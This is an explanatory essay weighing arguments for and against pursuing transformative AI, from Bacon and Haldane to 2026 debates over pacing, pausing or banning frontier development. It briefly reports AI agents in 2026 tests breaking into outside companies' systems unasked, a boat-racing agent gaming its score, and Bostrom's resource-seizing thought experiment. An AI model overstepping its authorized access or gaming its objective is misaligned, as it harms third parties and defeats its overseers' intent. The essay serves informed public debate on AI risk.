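# Arguments for and against pursuing transformative AI despite its risks

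## What the dispute is about

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A handful of companies are trying to build it, and some of the people who run them expect both enormous benefits and serious danger. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has also put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The dispute is over what people should do about such a technology. It is older than AI, as scientists, philosophers, religious leaders and engineers have argued for a century over whether to build things that could do immense good and immense harm.

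### Transformative AI and superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AI could be transformative without reaching that level. A system no cleverer than a competent engineer might transform the economy if a company could run ten million copies of it cheaply.

Under an executive order of September 29, 2026, US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, on the legal news site Mondaq, the new term covers everything the old one did, so even a spam filter counts as "Super Intelligence" in a federal report. People arguing over whether to build superintelligence still use the word in its older, much stronger sense.

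The abilities of AI systems at the end of 2026 are uneven. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for 167 years. The proof, produced with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, as Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. In computer security, according to Business Standard, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could, given the right tools and access, find unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

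Software work is the third example and has the longest record of measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times people on a set of tasks and then finds how long a task each model can complete. Timothy Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the model behind the original ChatGPT managed tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, managed tasks that take one about 12 hours, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

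In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

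So these systems are not superintelligent in the sense above, and people disagree widely about how far they are from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, said that people had named solving the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted his remark in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, but also gave the opposite reading, that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

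### The dangers

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The usual cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. (Alignment is the work of preventing this.) In a famous example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, someone asks an AI system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to improve its chances. The system does this without malice, because more resources help it reach its goal and nobody gave it a reason to leave the planets alone. Claude helped prove the hypothesis without doing anything of the kind. That is some reassurance, but Bostrom was worried about a system with the power to seize those resources. Misalignment has already occurred on a small scale. AI agents under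 test in 2026 broke into outside companies' systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

Misuse is a separate problem, in which an AI system does what its user wants but the user wants to do harm, for example by shutting down a power grid or making a biological weapon. Aligning the system more closely with the user's wishes doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, so developers need other defenses, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and controlling who can use the models.

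The third danger is concentration of power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A government or company whose AI systems did all of that work would need people's consent much less. Restrictions on AI could also concentrate power. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, supports tougher scrutiny of dangerous capabilities but opposes rules that would give today's leading companies control over the most advanced AI, The Indian Express reported.

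Any of these could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's chance of a good future. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow could qualify even if billions of people remained alive. Mass unemployment, which is prominent in the wider debate, would not qualify unless something made it permanent and much worse.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, bears on all of them because it could shorten the time people have to respond. Suppose human researchers need twelve months to build one generation of models, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. Even an endless series of generations would then take only two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months). Real research would not go so neatly, because experiments need chips and time, and the problems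 may get harder as fast as the researchers get better. Business Standard reported that OpenAI maintains fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening, but acknowledges that its agents complete some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. According to Newsroom America, METR suggested in November 2026 that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

### The range of positions

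The people at one end of the dispute want to accelerate AI development. Among people in power, US President Donald Trump comes closest to this position. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he told a White House audience in September 2026, adding that there would probably be no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). Even he does not fully hold this position, because the accord he signed that day is a set of voluntary safety commitments.

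Building carefully means letting each developer decide how fast to go. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that companies already have reason to make their systems safe, because customers will not want agents that ignore instructions and courts can hold companies liable for harm. Mathur (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Meta delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and did not ask competitors to wait.

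Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei is its best-known advocate. In July 2026, before his essay, 1,171 employees of frontier companies (those that train the most capable AI models of their time) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

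A pause is a temporary stop to making the most capable AI systems more capable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants one as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he proposes using the pause to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

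A ban prohibits building superintelligence and has no fixed end date. Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, argues for a worldwide ban in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He thinks pacing only postpones the threat. His ban would still allow AI for defense, science and business.

These proposals differ in both scope and length, so they can't simply be ranked from loosest to strictest. Lifland's pause would stop more kinds of work than Miotti's ban, but for less time. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, would combine the wide scope with the long duration. He told The Indian Express that the world needs an immediate, indefinite moratorium on all frontier AI development.

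Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development of their models, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the idea outright, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details were unfinished, according to The Business Times.

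### How people weigh the outcomes

Much of the argument relies on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, if building an AI system has a 90 percent chance of increasing human welfare by 100 units and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that reduces it by 500, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. If not building it has a value of 0, building it is the better choice. But if the disaster would reduce welfare by 2,000 units, the expected value is 90 − 200 = −110, and not building it is better, even though the probabilities are the same. Two people can therefore agree on every technical forecast and still disagree about whether to build the system, because they disagree about how bad a disaster would be.

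The example treats the 10 percent chance of disaster as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei compares this view to rolling dice and objects that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The calculation can include this effect. If extra safety work cut the benefit to 80 and the chance of disaster to 2 percent, then even with the disaster at 2,000, the expected value would be 0.98 × 80 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 38.4, and building would be worthwhile again. Much of the disagreement is about whether any amount of safety work can reduce the risk that much.

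Risks also play out over time, so it is useful to measure them by their hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster or death happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small rates add up, so at a steady hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, and for a century it is about 37 percent. The two hazards that matter most here are the risk of catastrophe from AI, which might fall if developers took longer, and the ordinary risk of dying that every living person faces each year. Delay does nothing to reduce this second risk, but advanced medicine might.

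Discounting means giving less weight to benefits and harms the later they come. At 3 percent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 5 percent of the same benefit today (1 ÷ 1.03^100); at 1 percent it counts for about 37 percent. One reason economists give for discounting is that later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. Another is that humanity may not survive to receive later benefits, and discounting for that risk amounts to applying a hazard rate. The contested reason is that people simply prefer benefits sooner. Many philosophers agree that people behave this way but deny that this justifies giving less weight to a future person's suffering.

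People also disagree about whose welfare to count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future. On a person-affecting view, human extinction would be the loss of roughly eight billion lives. An impersonal view adds everyone who would have been born later, which would be a trillion more people if 100 million were born each year for the next 10,000 years. Someone who takes the impersonal view and does not discount future welfare will accept a long delay for a small reduction in extinction risk. Delay is harder to justify on a person-affecting view, since an eighty-year-old today gains nothing from a cure that arrives in 2070.

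### Whether, when, how, and who decides

People who think they disagree about AI in general are often answering different questions. One is whether anyone should build transformative AI or superintelligence at all. Another is whether to build it this decade or after some decades of further research. A third is how to build it, including training methods, testing, security and outside inspection. The last is who should decide, such as the companies, their governments, international bodies or the public.

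Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about timing. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years. Zuckerberg and Amodei agree more about how to manage the risks than their public quarrel suggests, since both favor independent evaluators and both accept that a company should sometimes hold a model back. They disagree about whether each company should make that decision for itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and concludes that this is a reason to take the decision away from people like Amodei.

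The answers also depend on one another. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that AI outside human control is "not worth pursuing", as The Indian Express quoted him, which makes whether to build AI depend on how it is built. An open letter of October 2025, whose signers ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, involves all four questions. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said this was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. The 30-word text does not specify who would judge whether the scientists agreed and the public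 had consented.

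## The case for mastering nature, from Bacon to the AI companies

For most of history the worst human suffering had natural causes. Infections killed children, harvests failed, and nobody knew enough to do much about either. An old argument for powerful technology is that if people suffer because they can't control nature, they should learn to control it.

Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman, made the classic case for mastering nature in *Novum organum* (1620). He complained that the philosophy Europe had inherited from the Greeks had produced hardly a single experiment that improved anyone's life. He wrote that the true aim of the sciences is to give human life new discoveries and powers. Knowledge brings power because someone who doesn't know what causes an effect can't produce it at will or prevent it.

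Bacon knew that people could use discoveries for wicked ends, but replied that the same is true of courage, strength and wealth. He expected that once humanity had recovered its rightful power over nature, sound reason and true religion would govern its use. He gave little argument for that expectation, although his whole case depends on it. He was more cautious in his fiction. In *New Atlantis*, an unfinished story published soon after he died in 1626, a research institute on a remote island pursues "the effecting of all things possible". Its members decide together which discoveries to publish. They swear to keep the rest secret, and hide some even from the state.

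### Haldane's "Daedalus"

Three centuries later, a world war had given people more reason to worry about misuse. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane had fought in that war, and on February 4, 1923 he read a paper on the future of science to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society. He named it *Daedalus*, after the craftsman of Greek myth who built wings for himself and his son Icarus. The published version (Haldane, 1924) begins with a battle he saw in 1915, in which the shell smoke looked like the main actor and the few visible soldiers like its servants. He then recalls watching a new star from India, and wonders whether the inhabitants of some world had caused it through a too successful experiment with radioactivity.

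He began with the case against science, then spent most of the lecture on what science, especially biology, might do. He presented several of his predictions as an essay that a "rather stupid undergraduate" would write 150 years later, in about 2073.

| What Haldane predicted | When | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine practically abolishes infectious disease | Worldwide after 1958, except for parts of India | Smallpox is gone, but infections still kill millions of people a year |
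| A new alga takes nitrogen from the air and doubles wheat yields on poor soil | From 1940 | No such alga exists; fertilizer and plant breeding raised yields instead |
| Babies develop outside the body | First in 1951; over 70 percent of British births by 2073 | Doctors have fertilized eggs outside the body since the 1970s, but every pregnancy still needs a womb |
| Windmills power England, with surplus energy stored as hydrogen | In 400 years | Wind supplies close to a third of Britain's electricity; hydrogen storage is rare |
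| Doctors replace the hormone that women lose in middle age | No date | Doctors have prescribed it since the 1940s |

This is a respectable record for 1923, but Haldane failed to foresee the importance of nuclear energy, even though he was a well-informed scientist who was looking for dangers and had joked about this one. He did not much believe in the commercial possibilities of artificial radioactivity. Twenty-two years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nuclear power stations followed in the 1950s.

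The lecture's best-known passage explains why people fear inventions. Haldane said that every great invention, from fire to flying, was "hailed as an insult to some god". He thought biological inventions fared worse because they change how people relate to animals or to one another, and so look like perversions at first, though they tend to end as rituals. He asked his audience to imagine hearing about milk for the first time. People take a fluid meant for a calf, drink it, and let some of it rot into cheese. Yet the practice had come to seem so natural that his contemporaries found milking a cow by electricity slightly disgusting.

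If Haldane is right, a feeling of horror at a new technology is weak evidence against it. But he took his examples from practices that people kept, and people were right to be horrified by some inventions. *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, adds that Haldane offered no evidence that anyone was ever revolted by milk, and that he had no standard for telling when a change in morals is an improvement.

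He conceded a great deal to the other side. He expected the next world war to leave nobody behind the front line, and thought there was a fair chance that it would put off any world government for a couple of thousand years. "No beliefs, no values, no institutions are safe," he warned, and he would not say whether humanity would survive its new powers. To the charge that man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches, he answered that science makes old evils so destructive that ordinary people finally abolish them. The war had done more for the idea of international government, he thought, than centuries of idealists. (Bertrand Russell, replying to him, doubted that people were kind enough to use such power well.)

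A second world war did come, and since 1945 the great powers have avoided fighting each other directly, which fits Haldane's theory fairly well. But the theory holds only if enough people survive a catastrophe to learn from it.

### Andreessen and Amodei

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, holds a much simpler version of the view. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote, "We had a problem of pandemics, so we invented vaccines," and made the same point about starvation, darkness, cold and isolation. He thinks more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. He singles out AI as a "universal problem solver" and calls slowing it down a form of murder, because AI could have prevented deaths. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture only about 2 percent of the value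 they create, and the public gets the rest.

Some problems that technology created took more than technology to solve. Chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Chemists found substitutes, but governments also had to agree, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to phase out the old chemicals.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) explains in much more detail how AI would produce the benefits. He starts with what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task speeds up when the people or machines doing it get smarter. He thinks these returns are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, and many could have come sooner. Biologists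 had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He does not expect a hundredfold speedup, because cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the effect. By contrast, regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in about nine months.

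He forecasts that within those five to ten years medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He is less confident about economics. Growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world is his "dream scenario". Ten years of it would multiply output about sixfold (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2) and, if the population stayed the same, raise income per person in Sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to about $12,000. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy or peace.

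The lifespan forecast is the weakest. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to about 75. But much of that increase came from fewer children dying. If a third of all people die at the age of one and the rest live to 60, life expectancy is about 40 (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 60). If those children also lived to 60, life expectancy would rise to 60, though no adult would live longer. Reaching 150 would require slowing aging, which nobody has done in humans.

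Most of the forecasts can't be checked yet, because Amodei's timelines begin only when "powerful AI" exists. He defined that as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running in millions of copies. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he still put it at least one to two years away. AI had clearly met one part of the definition, the ability to prove unsolved theorems, by November 2026, when Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. This is good evidence that intelligence produces results quickly in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. It is weaker evidence about medicine, where those delays are the main obstacle.

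By mid-2026 the evidence in medicine was mixed. Shimabukuro (2026), a review written with help from ChatGPT, found that AI had sped up protein modeling, vaccine design and automated laboratories, but found no clinical evidence yet for the forecasts about cancer, Alzheimer's or lifespan. AI has not raised any poor country's growth to anywhere near 20 percent a year.

Amodei still stands by the medical forecast but has become more worried about everything else to do with AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive, a worry close to Haldane's image of the baby with the matches. By September 2026, he was asking for AI development to slow down.

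### The argument and the record behind it

The versions differ in tone, but they share a structure:

1. Much human misery has natural causes that people could remove if they knew enough.
2. New technology has so far removed far more misery than it has caused.
3. The next powerful technology will do the same, and people will be able to repair the harm it does.
4. People ought to build whatever they can expect to reduce misery on balance.

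Therefore, people ought to build transformative AI.

The evidence for the second premise is very strong. Around 1800, more than 40 percent of the world's children died before their fifth birthday. In 2023, fewer than 4 percent did. At the old rate, more than 50 million of the roughly 130 million children born each year would die before age five, but the actual number is about 5 million. Clean water, vaccines, antibiotics and better food all contributed to the decline.

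Smallpox is the best single example. It killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than all of the century's wars by most estimates. In 1722, when doctors in England were beginning to inoculate against it, a London clergyman preached that the practice was sinful because God sends diseases to test and punish people. This is the reaction Haldane described. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

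Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, more than 180 years before the disease was eradicated. Eradication also took an international campaign, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War. Health workers tracked down each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. More intelligence might have shortened the wait, but much of the delay was political and logistical. The Soviet Union, which donated much of the vaccine, was also secretly producing the smallpox virus as a weapon.

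The gains have also spread unevenly. In 1800 income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth, according to the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. But child deaths have fallen steeply in Mali too, so the income gap is a reason to care about who gets a technology and when, and hardly a reason to wish the Industrial Revolution had never happened.

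### From past gains to the next technology

The third premise is much harder to defend. Suppose humanity has introduced 100 major technologies and none has caused a global disaster. How likely is the 101st to cause one?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for problems like this. Assume that every technology has the same unknown chance p of causing a disaster, and that before seeing any evidence we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n technologies without a disaster, we average the possible values of p, giving more weight to those that made a clean record likely:

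∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For n = 100, this gives 1 in 102, or just under 1 percent. But by the same rule, the chance of at least one global disaster in the next 100 technologies is 100 in 201, or almost half.

The rule also works only if the next technology resembles the others. Most of the 100 would be things like the bicycle and the sewing machine, which could not have caused a global disaster. If we count only technologies that could plausibly kill a large share of humanity, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, the list might have two entries, and Laplace's rule gives 1 in 4. I would not trust either number, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on which technologies we compare AI to. Unlike vaccines and steam engines, AI can design other technologies and pursue goals.

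Extinction raises a further problem because nobody could observe a record that ended in it. If each technology has a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 technologies. If the chance is 5 percent for each technology, humanity's chance of surviving all 100 is about 0.6 percent. Survival therefore seems to favor the lower risk by about 150 to 1. But at either level of risk, everyone alive to check the record finds no extinctions, so some philosophers conclude that the record is no evidence about which level is the true one.

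Others reply that survival is still evidence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. The dispute is unsettled, but it matters less for smaller disasters, which leave witnesses. No invention has killed a tenth of humanity within a few years, and people would have noticed if one had. Near misses also leave witnesses, and including those such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 makes the record look worse than counting disasters alone.

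### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white and gray balls but no black one. Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck, because people have rarely been able to tell a ball's color before drawing it, and they can't put a ball back by un-inventing a technology.

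His main example is nuclear weapons. They need enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and expensive facilities can make. If physics had allowed anyone to build a bomb at home from ordinary materials, cities could hardly have survived, since a tiny fraction of the population would have been enough to destroy them. Physicists in the early 1930s had no way to know whether bombs would be that easy to make.

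The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make it extremely likely that civilization will be devastated, unless the world becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. Governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and no world authority can stop governments. Bostrom considered far more intensive surveillance and stronger global government, though these carry their own danger of permanent tyranny. He did not conclude that people should stop inventing.

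The urn metaphor makes the future look more fixed than it is. Whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on the defenses people have when it arrives, and people can sometimes study a technology's dangers before they develop it. For example, some biologists had been working toward mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. They publicly abandoned the work after studying the danger that immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria.

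AI would mainly make us draw from the urn faster. Suppose one new technology in 1,000 is a black ball. At ten new technologies a year, the chance of drawing a black ball is about 1 percent a year. At 100 a year, the tenfold speedup Amodei hopes for, it is about 9.5 percent. AI would also speed up the development of vaccines and other defenses, so the result depends on whether those defenses come in time.

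### Power in obedient machines

Making AI obedient would not remove this danger. Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, argued in a 2025 talk that what matters most is the power superintelligence confers, whether people or machines wield it (Nielsen, 2025, *ASI existential risk*). A deep understanding of nature can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence built to find helpful truths would also find closely related dangerous ones, and it would let people with little expertise use them.

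Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists. Police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

Developers already train AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Armies will not want models that withhold military knowledge, and different groups will disagree about which truths are too dangerous. Nielsen therefore argues that an unrestricted system is easier to build than one with limits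 that everyone accepts.

Nielsen argues that alignment research can bring dangerous capabilities closer even as it reduces the risk that machines escape control, because making AI more obedient also makes it easier to sell. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and its success helped start the race to superintelligence. He does not want uncontrolled AI and hopes he is wrong, but he thinks safety researchers should mostly work on governance and defenses outside the AI companies.

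The argument depends on whether attack stays easier than defense, and Nielsen admits that nobody has more than rough models of this. A government with superintelligent help could screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks early and design vaccines within days. Nielsen regards this as the best objection to his view. Societies have usually let innovations go ahead and dealt with problems as they appeared, and he expects this approach to keep working in the short term.

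He also raises a historical objection to his own argument. Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have thought ruin was certain. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. But they had about 7,000 years to do it, and Amodei's forecast would fit a century of progress in biology into ten years.

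## The case against hubris, from Icarus to the 2026 encyclical

Bacon expected sound reason and true religion to govern humanity's new powers. The oldest objection to his program is that they won't, because people who gain great power tend to overestimate themselves. This is usually called hubris, from the Greek word for the arrogance that comes before a fall.

The case against hubris takes most of its imagery from three old stories. In the Greek myth, Icarus enjoys flying on the wings his father made so much that he heads toward the sun. The heat melts the wax holding the feathers, and he falls into the sea and drowns. In the Book of Genesis, the people of Babel start building a tower to reach heaven and make themselves famous, and God stops them by confusing their language. In a Jewish legend, Rabbi Löw of Prague brings a clay man, the golem, to life as a servant. In many versions, it runs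 wild and he has to turn it back into clay.

None of this is evidence, since the storytellers chose the endings. The stories are also less hostile to technology than people remember. In Ovid's version, Daedalus warns his son against flying too low as well as too high, because sea spray would weigh down the wings, and Daedalus himself lands safely. But critics of technology have drawn at least four claims from such stories that can be argued about:

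1. New power goes mostly to people who are already powerful.
2. Builders overestimate how well they can control what they build.
3. Human power grows faster than the wisdom to use it.
4. Some human limits are worth keeping even if technology could remove them.

Evidence can count for or against the claims about domination and control. It can also count for or against the claim about wisdom, once people agree on what wisdom means, which is partly a cultural question. The claim that a limit is worth keeping depends on what a person values, and often on religion, so no experiment can prove it.

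### Who gets the power

The philosopher Bertrand Russell answered Haldane within a year or so. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) feared that science would mostly "promote the power of dominant groups", because it helps people get what they want without improving their desires. He compared people to dogs, which inherited the fierce appetite that wolves need when food is scarce and so overeat when it is plentiful. He thought people's instincts for power and rivalry were just as badly suited to an industrial world, where they lead to too much fighting, a much more dangerous excess than the dogs' overeating.

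He also explained how inventions concentrate power. Before the telegraph, ambassadors and provincial governors decided most things for themselves, because they could not wait for orders. The telegraph let a government send orders quickly, and the railway let it send troops if anyone disobeyed. Modern printing made one large newspaper much cheaper to produce than many small ones, which made opinion more uniform. Russell expected governments to grow still stronger over the next fifty years or so, and to serve whoever controlled weapons and raw materials. He thought democracy might survive in the West, but mainly in form, with the powerful managing voters through schools and the press.

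Russell thought the inventors' good intentions would not help much. Scientists who propose a reform, he wrote, imagine that people like themselves will run it, but ordinary officials will. He expected governments to win the right to sterilize people they considered mentally deficient, a goal he approved of, and then to treat opposition to the government as proof of deficiency. Even a drug that made rulers kind would not help, he argued, because only people who were already kind would give it to them.

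Russell had warned clearly against domination, yet his only solid hope was that one group, "say the United States", would dominate the world by force and slowly relax into an orderly world government. He saw it as an advantage that such a government could make "subject races" have fewer children. He ended by wondering whether the collapse of civilization might be preferable.

The essay on this debate in The New Atlantis objects that if rivalry were as strong as Russell believed, life would be far more terrible than it is. It also uses his own example of early Quaker shopkeepers against him. They charged everyone the same fixed price because they thought haggling was a form of lying, and customers liked this so much that the shopkeepers grew rich. Their success suggests that decency need not always lose to worse instincts.

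The century since 1924 is a fair test of Russell's claim, and the results are mixed. Dictators used radio, railways and punched-card files much as he feared. But roughly half the world's countries are now democracies, far more than in his day, and the fall in child deaths reached even families with no power. Those families gained health and income, but Russell was writing about power. Ordinary people in democracies kept some power too, partly because governments and employers still needed their work. AI could remove that need, so these gains may be a poor guide to its effects.

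### What the machine was told to do

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it does.

His counterexample was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. A simple checkers program scores every legal move on factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, then plays the move with the highest score. Samuel's program also learned from past games by giving more weight to the factors that had gone along with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of practice it could beat Samuel, who knew exactly how it worked but still could not foresee its strategy.

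Wiener thought this made machines hard to stop in time. A driver going 100 kilometers an hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react will travel about 42 meters before braking, and so will hit a wall first seen 30 meters ahead, however good the brakes are. An off switch has the same weakness, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operators of fast machines to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they get no signals about where their legs are.

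The other half of Wiener's argument concerns what people ask machines to do. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes on a magic paw for £200. A man from the factory then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the father's son and that the company is offering the family £200. Wiener warned that a machine told to win a war game might similarly win on points while the country it was defending was destroyed. If people can't interrupt a machine once it starts, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

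Wiener took this further in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). Engineers of the time hoped to make dangerous systems failsafe, so that any breakdown would be harmless. Wiener replied that this works only against dangers that somebody has already understood. He also noticed that some people, whom he called "gadget worshipers", do not want control and like machines partly because they can shift the blame onto them. Armies mix a few blank cartridges with a firing squad's live ones for the same reason, so that no soldier has to know that he killed anyone.

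Experiments have supported Wiener's worry about badly stated purposes. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described an AI agent that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game. The agent earned points by hitting targets along the course, and its trainers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, it circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race.

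Today's language models interpret requests much less literally. Someone who asks one for a quick way to raise £200 will probably get advice about selling old furniture, because the model has learned from human writing what people usually mean. That removes some of the problem, but a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. For example, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, even though they could probably have explained why nobody wanted them to do that.

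The space shuttle provides unusually good data on whether builders in general overestimate their control, because NASA's staff had put numbers on the risk. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers were right and about 39 percent if the engineers were.

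So the people closest to the machine judged it well, unlike those who had to defend the program. Heads of AI companies belong to both groups. Amodei puts the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent, so simple overconfidence is an odd charge against him. A better version of the charge is that he and others think they can manage a risk that large while continuing to build AI.

Engineers have a good general answer to Wiener, which is that they learn from failures. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett calculated that the chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings around 1970 to about 1 in 13.7 million around 2020. Investigators achieved much of this improvement by studying one crash after another. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody would get a second try with superintelligence.

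### Acting on the worse forecast

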